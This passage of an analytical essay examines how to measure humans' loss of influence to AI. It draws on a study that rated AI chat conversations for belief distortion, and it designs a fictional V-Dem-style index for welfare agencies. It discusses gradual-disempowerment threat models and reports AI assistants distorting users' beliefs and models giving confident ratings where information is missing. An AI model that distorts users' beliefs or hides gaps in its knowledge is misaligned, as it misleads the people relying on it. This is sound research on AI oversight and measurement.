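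To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales. These conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. Opus gave exactly the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was at most one level off in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because each scale has only four levels. If all four were equally common, a model that always answered "mild" would be at most one level off 75% of the time.

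Small error rates also matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. About 1,140 conversations in the sample received a severe rating for distorted beliefs. If Opus had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the conversations it examined, about 1,100 of those ratings would be false, nearly the entire total. Fifty test conversations are far too few to rule this out. In a separate test, the screening model made the opposite error, wrongly removing about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

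Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers sometimes err and that their results are not precise estimates. Their 95% confidence intervals cover only sampling error, so the true uncertainty is larger. They also used only one human rater, so when the rater and Opus disagree, there is no way to know whether Opus was wrong or the rater was unusually strict. V-Dem uses several coders per country to answer this question.

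### How common it was

Severe disempowerment potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues point out that small shares still matter when the total is very large. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

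Moderate or severe potential was more common, and it depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Share of conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all use. A measure of adoption would therefore focus on programmers, whose conversations rarely had potential for disempowerment, rather than on people asking about their relationships. This is probably the best evidence so far that the objection to measuring adoption matters in practice.

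The researchers also looked for actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted or acted on a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user regretted an action. Some users had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of distorted value judgments. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never go back to the chatbot to say so. However, they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this part of the classification against.

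### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend, the researchers instead rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also seemed to increase that summer, then became less common toward the end of the period.

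The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it happened gradually over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases alone explain it. They also found that people were talking more about sensitive subjects, but the rates rose within those subjects too, so this shift cannot fully explain the increase.

The sample may have changed, since people who rate conversations are not typical users and their reasons for rating may shift. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, users rate only 700 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%, even though there are still 50 of them. The same thing could happen within each subject, so the researchers'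 check does not rule it out. They add that users may have become more comfortable revealing personal problems, or that more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. They do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

Changes in raters' standards are less of a concern here than for democracy indices, because the same model rated every month using the same written instructions. The rise therefore cannot come from a rater who grew stricter as the subject became popular.

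Asking users is also no substitute for measuring disempowerment, because a satisfaction survey would detect regret but miss false beliefs that users had adopted without realizing it. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were above average even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings were below average when users had acted on advice and regretted it.

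### From individuals to institutions

Sharma et al. and Oberman measure what happens to individuals, while Kulveit et al. deal with whole social systems, and Moon and Boudreaux deal with groups that make decisions. Adding up individual scores would not produce a score for an institution. If every resident of a city used AI wisely and wrote to the council with an accurate, sincere opinion about the forest, but an AI system decided the matter without considering the letters, the residents would have lost their influence even though their conversations with AI looked healthy.

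Sharma and colleagues recognize this gap, and write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest one link between the two. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well, distortions in individual conversations could spread to the economy and culture. The study does not test this, which would be hard to do with single conversations because the researchers could not follow the same user over time.

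The proposed AI Power Disparity Index addresses how unequal power is among people, rather than how much influence people have in total. These can change independently. If five executives ran the world economy with the help of AI, inequality would be extreme, but humans would still be in charge. If AI systems ran the economy and all people had equally little say, the world would score very well on a measure of inequality among people.

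Some writing on AI already draws on democracy data. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, for example, cites V-Dem's figure of 45 autocratizing countries in 2024 as background, but measuring disempowerment would mean using V-Dem's methods as well as its results. The ratings by Sharma and colleagues are the closest to an expert-coded indicator because they use fixed questions with ordered answers. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions so that others can rate other AI assistants on the same scale. But if each company used its own model as the rater, a difference between two assistants' scores might only mean that one rater was stricter. V-Dem can have the same problem when its coders each know only one country.

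## Building a disempowerment index on the same pattern

None of the existing proposals for measuring disempowerment produces a yearly score for an institution, as V-Dem does for a country. The small index below illustrates what that would take. No organization has proposed it, and the agency, its country and all its scores are fictional. The index covers a single government function, deciding who gets welfare benefits.

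Welfare claims are a good place to start because an agency decides thousands of similar cases, each with a clear result, and people who disagree can often appeal. Officials' discretion in applying rules is also one of the checks that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken. An index limited to these claims cannot show whether people are losing influence over the economy or culture, but its coders can know the institution they are rating.

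### Four components

The index has four components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Component | What coders judge | What a low score might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Whether people who answer to the public decide what the system aims for, such as how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to prevent fraud | The software supplier's default settings fix the balance, and no official has reviewed them |
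| Inspection | Whether officials, auditors and courts can find out why a claim succeeded or failed | The file contains a risk score and nothing else |
| Reversal | Whether officials can overturn decisions, and whether the agency could go back to deciding claims without the software | The caseworkers who knew how to assess a claim have left |
| Contestation | Whether claimants can get a person with authority to reconsider | Appeals go back through the same software |

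None of these descriptions mentions AI. An office staffed entirely by people can also ignore appeals, leaving claimants with just as little influence. Leaving AI out of the questions lets coders rate the years before the agency bought any software, which gives the index a baseline. To test whether AI caused a low score, the index would also need a factual indicator of AI use, such as the share of claims that software decides or recommends a decision on. If contestation fell as that share rose, but did not fall in similar countries that kept their caseworkers, AI would be a more likely cause.

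### A sample question and vignette

Each component would need several questions. One question for contestation would be, "When people challenge a decision on a welfare claim, does an official with the power to change it review the case from scratch?"

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never. Nobody responds to challenges, or the process that produced the decision simply runs again |
| 1 | Rarely. Officials confirm decisions without reading the evidence, except in a few cases, such as those that reach the press |
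| 2 | Sometimes. Officials read the evidence in a fair number of cases, but many claimants miss out, for example because they have no lawyer |
| 3 | Usually. Officials read the evidence in most cases, but routinely skip some kinds of claim |
| 4 | Almost always. Officials read the evidence in nearly every case and change decisions that it does not support |

Under the instructions, coders would describe what happened during the year, regardless of what the law requires. A legal right of appeal would earn no points by itself, and neither would an official's authority to change any decision if the official has no time to read the case files.

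Coders will still disagree about where "rarely" ends and "sometimes" begins. An anchoring vignette can show how strictly each of them draws that line:

> People can object to a decision online. An official handles every objection and can change the decision without asking a manager. The official sees the software's recommendation and a half-page summary, and has eight minutes per case. In about a quarter of cases, usually when an advice center has sent documents, the official opens the full file. By law, every claimant has a right to a personal review.

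A strict coder would probably answer 1 and a lenient coder 2. The vignette's last sentence is a deliberate distraction. Anyone who answers 4 is rating the law instead of the practice, and the staff should explain the question again before using that person's ratings. A full set would include a vignette near each of the four boundaries between scores.

The first draft of such a question is unlikely to be good enough. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem's question writers started in 2009 and revised their drafts together for two years. In 2011, more than 120 coders tested the questions on 12 countries, one easy and one hard case from each of six regions, and V-Dem revised the questions again. Researchers building a welfare index could test its questions on one agency that publishes a lot about its decisions and one that publishes very little.

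### Choosing the coders

The people who know most about automated welfare decisions tend to have a stake in them, or to see only part of the picture:

| Group | What they know best | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Daily practice in their own office | They may fear losing their jobs to software, or being punished for criticism |
| Appeals judges | How well decisions stand up to scrutiny | They see only the cases that people appeal |
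| Claimants' lawyers and advisers | The obstacles that claimants meet | They see the worst cases and may be campaigning for change |
| Agency managers | Who chose the objectives and settings | Their careers may depend on the system's success |
| The supplier's engineers | How the software works | Their employer profits from it |
| Academic researchers | How the agency compares with others | They may rely on the agency for data, or be known for strong opinions about AI |

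V-Dem selects coders on five criteria: expertise, a connection to the country, willingness to take the work seriously, impartiality, and a mix of professional backgrounds across the panel. The same criteria would work here, but impartiality needs a new definition. V-Dem is mainly concerned with coders' ties to parties and governments. A welfare index should also exclude people with a financial stake, including the supplier's employees and shareholders, recent consultants, and the managers who bought the system.

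This rule would exclude the engineers, who may be the only people able to explain how the software ranks claims. They can still contribute facts without giving ratings. For example, the index's staff could send them written questions and share the answers with every coder.

Professional stakes are harder to deal with, because excluding every coder who has one would leave hardly anybody. It is better to recruit from several groups, ask coders to declare their interests, and check whether the groups rate the same facts differently. The mix of groups should also stay stable from year to year, since replacing academics with claimants' lawyers could lower the score without any change at the agency.

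V-Dem's target of five coders per panel may be too few for a secretive agency. In V-Dem's raw ratings for 2023, Weidmann and colleagues found that coders' answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.25 points in Denmark and 1.25 in Rwanda. With five coders, the average rating then has a standard error of about 0.1 points for Denmark and nearly 0.6 for Rwanda. Twenty coders would only reduce the error for Rwanda to about 0.3.

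Keeping coders anonymous would also be difficult. A small country may have only a dozen judges who hear welfare appeals, so publishing a coder's profession could identify them. Publishing only broad categories such as "legal" and "academic" would be safer.

### Linking countries and sectors

To compare agencies, the index would need bridge coding between countries, as in V-Dem, and between sectors if it later covered taxes, immigration or hospitals.

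Suppose Maria, a legal scholar, rates welfare decisions in countries A and B, and Karim, an auditor, rates welfare and tax decisions in country A. Maria's ratings connect the two welfare panels, and Karim's connect the welfare panel in A with the tax panel in A. Together, these links let researchers compare welfare decisions in B with tax decisions in A, although nobody has rated both.

This works only if Karim applies the same standard to both sectors. He might be stricter about welfare because a wrongful refusal can leave a family without food, while a wrong tax bill is usually easier to survive. Paired vignettes could test this. Half of the coders, chosen at random, would read the vignette above, and the other half would read the same text about tax bills. If the welfare version received lower ratings on average, the gap would show how much stricter coders are about welfare, and the statistical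 model could adjust for it.

The first bridge coders should choose agencies that differ as much as possible, such as one that automates nearly everything and one that still works on paper. V-Dem initially asked its coders to pick countries with very different histories, because a coder who gives both high and low ratings reveals more about their thresholds.

### Language models as additional coders

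Language models could rate many more agencies than any human panel, at almost no cost. Weidmann and colleagues estimated that paying people to code one year of the 53 V-Dem questions they tested would cost several tens of thousands of euros. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. At the batch price it reports for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, all 9,063 answers would cost about 11 US cents.

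The models received V-Dem's questions with the name of a country and the year 2023, but no documents, so they had to answer from memory. JEV is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. The bottom two rows are the models from the original study:

| Model | Exact match with V-Dem | Exact match where V-Dem's score had changed since 2022 | Average difference from V-Dem, in points |
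|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 54% | 36% | −0.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 38% | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 35% | −0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 36% | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 46% | 29% | +0.50 |

The newer models match V-Dem slightly more often than GPT-4o overall, but they are hardly better on the scores that had changed from the previous year, which matter most to an index of gradual loss. V-Dem's score had changed in only 877 of the 9,041 scored cases. Copying the previous year's scores would therefore match V-Dem 90% of the time, far more often than any of these models, but would miss every change. The models may have difficulty with changed scores partly because a score that has just moved is probably close to the boundary between two answers.

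Even these results may overstate the newer models' accuracy. V-Dem published its 2023 scores before developers trained these models, so the models may be partly reproducing scores from their training data. They couldn't do this for a new welfare index, because it would have no published scores.

Averaging several models helps only if their errors differ. Weidmann and colleagues came close to V-Dem's scores by averaging GPT-4o and Llama, whose errors ran in opposite directions. The three newer models all score too low, so their average would still be off by about 0.14 points. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data* (2026) also warns that models with a common default can reinforce one another. In that study, replacing one model with another changed the level of support by almost 60 percentage points.

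Models can also be very overconfident. GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91%, but only 52% of them matched V-Dem. V-Dem's starting values depend partly on stated confidence, so adding a model like this to the panel would pull those values toward the model's answers. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its rate of agreement with V-Dem.

Models also often fail to report that they lack information. Denney and DiGiuseppe had them sort 37,709 terrorist incidents by type of attack, including 4,328 that human coders had classified as "unknown". Even when given the official definitions, JEV, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B each identified fewer than 3% of the unknown cases. This would be a serious flaw in a welfare index. If an agency keeps its methods secret, a coder should report that outsiders cannot tell how it decides claims, but a model might give a plausible rating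 instead.

### Giving the models something to read

Models do much better when they rate documents instead of answering from memory. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (AJPS, 2026), models read party manifestos and estimated each party's position on six policy dimensions. Their estimates typically correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92.

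Clear instructions seem to help too. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) reports that models matched expert coders at rating populism in leaders' speeches when given an adapted version of the coders' training material. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), capable models with detailed coding instructions agree with human coders about as well as the humans agree with one another.

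Welfare agencies produce many documents, including decision letters, appeal rulings, audit reports and contracts. A model could read 500 appeal rulings and record whether the official addressed the claimant's evidence in each one. Human coders would use the total when answering the question about contestation. But if officials start using AI to draft their rulings, the text could discuss the evidence at length even though no official had read it, so the model's count could rise while contestation got worse.

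Tracking change may remain difficult even with careful instructions. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four models list the main events of each decade in twelve countries and score the power of the state and of civil society. The civil society scores correlated with V-Dem's at 0.89 for China and 0.87 for France, but the correlations fell to 0.66 and 0.40 for changes from one decade to the next. Songhori also showed the models their own earlier scores before each new one, which keeps quiet periods stable but lets an early mistake affect all later scores.

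A disempowerment index has further reasons for caution about using an AI model as a rater that do not apply to V-Dem. The company that supplies the rating model might also supply the agency's software, so the model could be rating a system built on itself. Relying on the model would also let AI help judge whether people still have influence over AI.

Using models as research assistants would be safer. V-Dem's coders currently give ratings without recording the facts behind them. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that models collect background information with references for each country, year and indicator, and that coders then verify and rank this information. They outline a pilot study on version 16 of V-Dem to prepare for an experiment during the coding of version 17.

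Under this arrangement, coders may overlook whatever the model leaves out of its briefing, which is a small case of what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. The index's staff could measure the effect by giving the briefing to a randomly chosen half of the coders and comparing the two groups' ratings.

If a model does give ratings, they should appear separately from the human panel's score. An open-weight model would be best because the staff could keep using the same copy every year. When they replaced it, they could have the old and new models rate the same documents and vignettes, and use the difference to correct the series.

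### Combining the four scores

Suppose the statistical model turns the human coders' ratings into 0.9 for objectives (O), 0.9 for inspection (I), 0.8 for reversal (R) and 0.6 for contestation (C). The index combines them as V-Dem combines the parts of electoral democracy, half by multiplying and half by averaging, but with equal weights:

Index = ½ (O × I × R × C) + ½ (O + I + R + C) / 4

Now suppose contestation falls to 0.3 and nothing else changes:

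| | Simple average | Product | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestation at 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.389 | 0.594 |
| Contestation at 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.194 | 0.460 |

The index falls by about 0.13, while the simple average falls by 0.075. The larger fall makes sense if the components depend on one another, as they mostly do here. A claimant who cannot find out why the agency refused her has little to argue against, and an appeal achieves nothing if the officials who hear it cannot overturn the decision.

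The argument is weaker for objectives. If a legislature set sensible goals for a system whose decisions nobody could appeal, people would still have some influence through their votes. The averaging half of the formula counts that influence.

The formula also gives agencies a sensible incentive to fix their weakest component, since that raises their score the most. From the starting values, raising contestation, the weakest component, by 0.1 adds about 0.045 to the index, while raising objectives by the same amount adds about 0.034.

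A score of 0.594 suggests a loss of influence only when compared with a higher earlier score. Even an office with no software might have scored 0.65 in 2010, so 0.594 does not mean that people have lost 41% of their influence.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. The component scores would suit this purpose better than the index. For example, a government could require a score of at least 0.5 on every component. The agency would then fail because it scores 0.3 on contestation, whatever its total.

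### Dating a decline at the agency

Now suppose contestation falls gradually, by 0.05 a year, and the other components stay the same:

| Year | Contestation | Index | Total fall in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.594 | |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.572 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.527 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.482 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.460 | 0.13 |

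Under V-Dem's episode rule, with its thresholds of 0.01 and 0.10, the index would record an episode in year 5 and date its start to year 1. A simple average would not record one, because it would have fallen by only 0.075 after six years.

Contestation itself would have fallen by 0.10 by year 2. Applying the rule to each component as well as to the index would give a warning three years earlier, but with more false alarms, since any of the four components could dip by chance.

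The scores would have to be fairly precise for this to work. If each component has a standard deviation of 0.06, as V-Dem's liberal component for the United States does, and the errors are independent, the index would start with a 68% interval of about 0.55 to 0.64. Year 4 would be the first year whose interval doesn't overlap with that one.

An agency can replace its software much faster than a country can replace its constitution, which is an argument for scoring every quarter. But V-Dem's rule would need changes to work on quarterly scores. In the series above, the index falls by less than 0.006 a quarter, so it would never make the 0.01 fall needed to open an episode. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year would solve this and remove seasonal swings in the number of claims.

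Quarterly scoring adds little when the decline is slow, since the total fall would reach 0.10 after four and a half years instead of five. It is much more useful for sudden changes. Suppose an update on 1 October cuts contestation from 0.6 to 0.3. V-Dem's yearly figures are averages weighted by the number of days, so a yearly score calculated the same way would fall by only about 0.03 that year and show the full drop a year later, while a quarterly score would show the full drop in the quarter it happened.

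Asking coders for ratings four times a year would probably drive many of them away, since V-Dem already loses some who never finish a yearly survey. Welfare coders could instead fill out a survey once a year and enter the exact date of each change, as V-Dem's coders can. V-Dem publishes a separate dataset organized by date. Between surveys, the staff could follow the agency's quarterly statistics.

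### Pairing judgments with counts

Those statistics could also help to reveal whether coders have become stricter. Each judged component should therefore have a partner that someone can count:

| Component | Observable partner | How the count can mislead | How the coders can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Share of changes to the software's settings that a minister or legislature approved | Ministers approve settings they do not understand | They know what ministers announced, but not what the software does |
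| Inspection | Share of sampled decisions that an auditor can reproduce from the stated reasons | The agency prepares good files for the sample only | They assume that a detailed explanation is a true one |
| Reversal | Share of planted errors that officials catch and correct | Officials are more careful when they expect a test | They mistake the power to overrule for the habit of using it |
| Contestation | Share of automated decisions overturned on appeal | The share also depends on the software's accuracy and on who appeals | A few well-publicized cases influence their ratings |

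The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also proposes planting errors to test for rubber-stamping. A commenter pointed out that such tests focus on the kinds of failure people expect, and that officials who spot an error may respond slowly or stay silent for fear of liability. The table therefore counts errors that officials correct, not just those they notice.

Appeals are the most tempting statistic because many agencies already keep the figures, but they are easy to misread. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a year. The table shows one starting point and three ways in which things could change, assuming that officials only ever overturn refusals that were wrong:

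| | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Wrong refusals among the appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 320 | 16% | 32% |
| The software becomes more accurate | 500 | 1,800 | 200 | 160 | 9% | 32% |
| Officials stop reading the evidence | 1,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 8% | 16% |
| Only people with lawyers still appeal | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 160 | 40% | 16% |

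More accurate software and careless officials have almost the same effect on the overturn rate, although only careless officials make decisions harder to contest. When most people stop appealing, the rate more than doubles, so an agency could present its worst year as proof that appeals work. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the rise that Sharma and colleagues found in user-rated conversations.

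The last column measures contestation much better, but it requires knowing how many refusals were wrong, including those that nobody appealed. Experienced caseworkers could estimate this by deciding a random sample of refused claims again without seeing the original result. If they judged 100 out of 1,000 to be wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 8% and 12%. The agency would need to keep enough skilled caseworkers to do this, which the reversal component also covers.

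The index should publish the counts next to the ratings instead of averaging the two. If both get worse, stricter coders are less likely to be the reason. If only one does, the staff can use the disagreement, which an average would hide, to decide where to investigate.

### What to fix and publish in advance

Anyone who can choose the rules after seeing the scores can often find a rule that produces the result they want. With a threshold of 0.10, the agency above is in decline by year 5. With a threshold of 0.15, it has no episode even in year 6. The organization running the index should therefore settle and publish the following before it releases any scores:

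- The exact questions, answers and instructions. If the wording has to change later, the same coders should answer both versions for at least one year, so that users can see how much of any change in the scores comes from the new wording.
- The formula and weights, along with the results under a few alternatives, including a simple average.
- The thresholds for opening, confirming and ending an episode.
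- The definition of every count, including its denominator. "Share overturned" means little unless readers know whether it refers to all decisions or only to appeals.
- The rules for excluding coders with a financial stake, and for removing ratings that look careless. V-Dem keeps the original ratings of the few coders it has removed in its archived files, so others can check what difference the removals made.
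- The policy on revisions. Old releases should remain available, and each new one should list the past scores that changed and why.

Every release should include each coder's anonymized ratings, so that researchers who distrust the statistical model can run their own. If language models produced any of the ratings, *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data* provides a useful list of what to record: the exact model, the date, the prompts, any limits on the response, and the raw output.

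Vignettes are the exception to early publication, because coders should first see them when rating them, and a language model might otherwise have been trained on them. The staff could publish each set after replacing it.

The agency will know the rules too, and may try to improve its figures without improving its decisions. It could lower the overturn rate by privately settling strong appeals before a ruling. Keeping the measures secret would prevent some of this, but outsiders could no longer check the index. A random audit is better protection, because the agency cannot know in advance which refusals the caseworkers will decide again.

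## Where the comparison with democratic decline fails

The fictional welfare index uses V-Dem's scales, formula and dating rule, but losing influence to AI differs from losing democracy in several ways. Some of these differences would only make the index harder to run, while others change what a falling score means.

### No completed case to learn from

Marina Nord and colleagues draw on data for 202 countries and territories since 1789, and Nord counts 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023. Researchers can look up how many of those declines destroyed a democracy, how long they took, and how early a given rule would have flagged them. No such record exists for disempowerment by AI, because no society has yet lost its influence to AI.

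Even as cases accumulate, small numbers will be weak evidence. Suppose researchers follow 20 agencies whose scores fall and later all recover. They could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of such declines are permanent. After 198 recoveries in a row, the limit would be 1.5%. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, which is not true of agencies that run the same supplier's model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models.

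Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a loss of human power that would be global and permanent. It could happen only once, so a completed example would come too late to be useful.

This weakens warnings based on the scores more than it weakens the scores themselves. V-Dem's model compares coders with one another, so it would work the same way even if no democracy had ever collapsed. Even the exponent in its Liberal Democracy Index was set using a hypothetical country. But nobody running a welfare index could justify a statement such as "agencies below 0.4 rarely recover".

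Partial cases could help a little. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach more people, while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. A count of cultural output would therefore be a poor measure of cultural influence. The comparison is limited, since those peoples lost influence to other humans.

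Older software is a closer match for AI than democratic decline is. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues note that programs for credit scoring, hiring and policing had already weakened accountability by hiding decisions inside proprietary systems. Researchers could study what happened to appeals in those fields and use the results to test thresholds for a single office, though not for a whole society.

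### Nobody in charge of the decline

Nord and Lindberg (2025) write in a V-Dem policy brief that the main drivers of today's gradual democratic declines are elected leaders who deliberately dismantle democratic institutions. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such a leader, through many separate decisions to adopt AI.

Some of V-Dem's questions are about what a government does, such as whether it attempts to censor the media. If readers switch to AI summaries and half the country's newspapers close, the correct answer could still be 4, the best score, because the government hasn't attempted to censor anything. Coders also know where to look when they know who is responsible for a decline, so once a leader has packed one court, they will watch the other courts.

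Still, an index can measure a loss without identifying who caused it. Under V-Dem's rule, India's decline began five years before Modi took office. A question such as "Who can overturn this decision?" has an answer whether or not anyone planned the arrangement.

Some people may also gain influence without trying to. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a government that buys an AI model and thereby adopts the developer's choices about which requests to refuse and which views to treat as legitimate. Those choices shape public administration, although no voter or official made them. Because buyers can often customize a model, the researchers expect the problem to be worst where a government lacks the skills to do so. A coder could rate this by checking whether the agency has examined the default settings and changed any.

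The lack of a leader doesn't rule out an index, but the index would need different questions. Not having a leader matters more for recovery, because countries often recover from democratic decline by removing the person in charge.

### How often declines reverse

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts cases where democratization soon followed a decline in democracy and was at least partly a reaction to it. In Zambia, for example, democracy declined under Presidents Michael Sata and Edgar Lungu until the opposition won the 2021 election. Ghana's democratization in 1992 doesn't count as a reversal of its 1981 coup, because the military regime had by then ruled for a decade and reshaped the country's institutions.

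The published version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), calls these episodes "U-turns" and finds that 102 of the 198 declines since 1900 (52%) became one. For the last 30 years the figure is 73%. Of all U-turns, 90% restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

These figures include declines that began in autocracies. Nord and Lindberg use the same data to look at the 99 that began in democracies:

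| Declines that began in democracies | Result |
|---|---|
| Democracy broke down, since 1900 | Roughly 80% |
| Democracy broke down, since 1994 | 40 of the 49 with a known outcome |
| Democracy broke down and then returned in a U-turn, since 1900 | 46% |
| Average time from the start of the decline to the turnaround | Within 5 years in most U-turns |

This follows declines to their outcomes, so it comes close to the calculation that the 2026 report's list of current declines could not support. Another 15 of the 64 declines since 1994 were still undecided in 2023. The breakdown rate since 1994 would be 63% if democracy survived in all 15 and 86% if it survived in none. Either way, most democracies that started to decline broke down, and many of those later returned to democracy.

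The recoveries may not last. In Somer and McCoy's data, only Sri Lanka had held its regained level for more than five years. Their result and the 90% figure can both be right, because a country can complete a U-turn and then decline again. The 2026 report now cites Zambia as an example of how fragile U-turns can be. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg listed the United States among the democracies that had survived a decline. The country then had its steepest one-year fall on record.

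None of these rates can be applied directly to AI, because the reversals depended on people whose votes, rulings or protests still had an effect. Where democracy survived, voters usually removed the leader, as in Brazil and Poland, or courts stepped in, as in South Korea. Where it broke down and returned, Nord and Lindberg point to mass protest, a united opposition, judges and foreign pressure. Carothers and Carrier (2025), in *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding*, describe a handful of countries where elections brought in leaders who promised to restore democracy. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such action less effective, for instance by letting a state predict unrest and prevent it.

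Early on, though, elections and courts would still work, and voters could choose a government that promised to bring the caseworkers back. Reversal probably becomes less likely as the loss grows, which is a good reason to measure it early. Kulveit and colleagues have not shown when the loss would become irreversible. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, showing this would require evidence that no realistic way back remains.

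Replacing a minister would also achieve less than replacing an autocrat, because the software and the supplier's contract would stay. The agency would need trained people to take the work back, and it might run short of them even before it relies much on AI. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies and workers will stop investing in skills as soon as they expect AI to take over the work. If nobody trains as a caseworker after 2027 because the job seems doomed, an agency that still decides every claim by hand in 2030 will already have fewer people who could take over again if it later adopts AI and wants to reverse the decision. An index should therefore count trainees as well as current staff.

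### A loss that people may prefer

Suppose an agency automates most of its decisions and its index falls from 0.70 to 0.50, but the average wait for a decision drops from twelve weeks to two and wrongful refusals fall by half. Many claimants would welcome the change. It seems odd to call it a decline, and even odder to list the agency alongside governments that censor newspapers.

Democratic backsliding can be popular too, and voters sometimes approve it directly. But people who support a leader's attack on the courts may gain nothing from it, whereas a family that receives its benefits ten weeks sooner has plainly gained something. Kulveit and colleagues accept this point about relative disempowerment in culture, which they say is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to change course later.

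Whether the lower score is a loss depends on why influence matters. If influence is only a means to good decisions, and the software makes better ones, people have lost little. If it also protects people against future bad decisions, good results in ordinary years don't show that the loss is small. The automated office might serve people well for nine years, until a new government changes one setting and the software starts refusing disabled applicants. At a score of 0.70, officials would probably notice and correct this, but at 0.50 they might not. Some people also value having a say for its own sake, and for them the lower score is a loss even if the software makes better decisions.

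Some autocracies' economies grow quickly, but V-Dem does not add points for growth, so readers can judge growth and democracy separately. A disempowerment index could likewise publish waiting times and error rates beside its score without including them in it. Prosperity would not refute a finding of disempowerment, since Sienicki and Sienicki note that the two could coexist even if the disempowerment were permanent.

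"People chose this" also depends on which people are meant. In the example, the agency's managers, not the claimants, chose the software. A fair test would be whether the people affected had a say and could still reverse the decision.

### Yearly scores and fast technology

V-Dem's rule can take five years to confirm a slow decline, and AI changes much faster than that. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for a stricter measure that requires 80% success. At that rate, the length would double fifteen times in five years, growing more than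 30,000-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but an index that can take five years to confirm a decline seems too slow to keep up with it.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the length of task an AI can complete doesn't measure how much influence people have lost. An agency that takes three years to buy new software will change slowly even if AI improves quickly. The five-year delay also applies only to slow declines. A fall of 0.10 in one year would show up in the next release, as the American decline did.

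Readers would still learn of a sudden loss late. If an agency handed its decisions to AI in January and the index came out in March the next year, they would find out after fourteen months. At the same pace, AI would by then complete tasks about eleven times as long as in January. Quarterly scores or a public log of major changes would shorten this delay.

Speed is a bigger problem for the survey questions. V-Dem's researchers spent two years revising their questions, long enough for six doublings. A question about whether officials read a chatbot's recommendation could be useless by the time coders answer it, because the agency may have stopped consulting officials by then. Questions that don't mention AI, such as whether anyone with authority reconsiders a case, should stay useful longer.

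### When coders rely on AI

Many people now get information from AI assistants, but it is unclear how many expert coders do. If the practice spread among coders, the index could become less accurate as AI became more important, which is when people would need it most.

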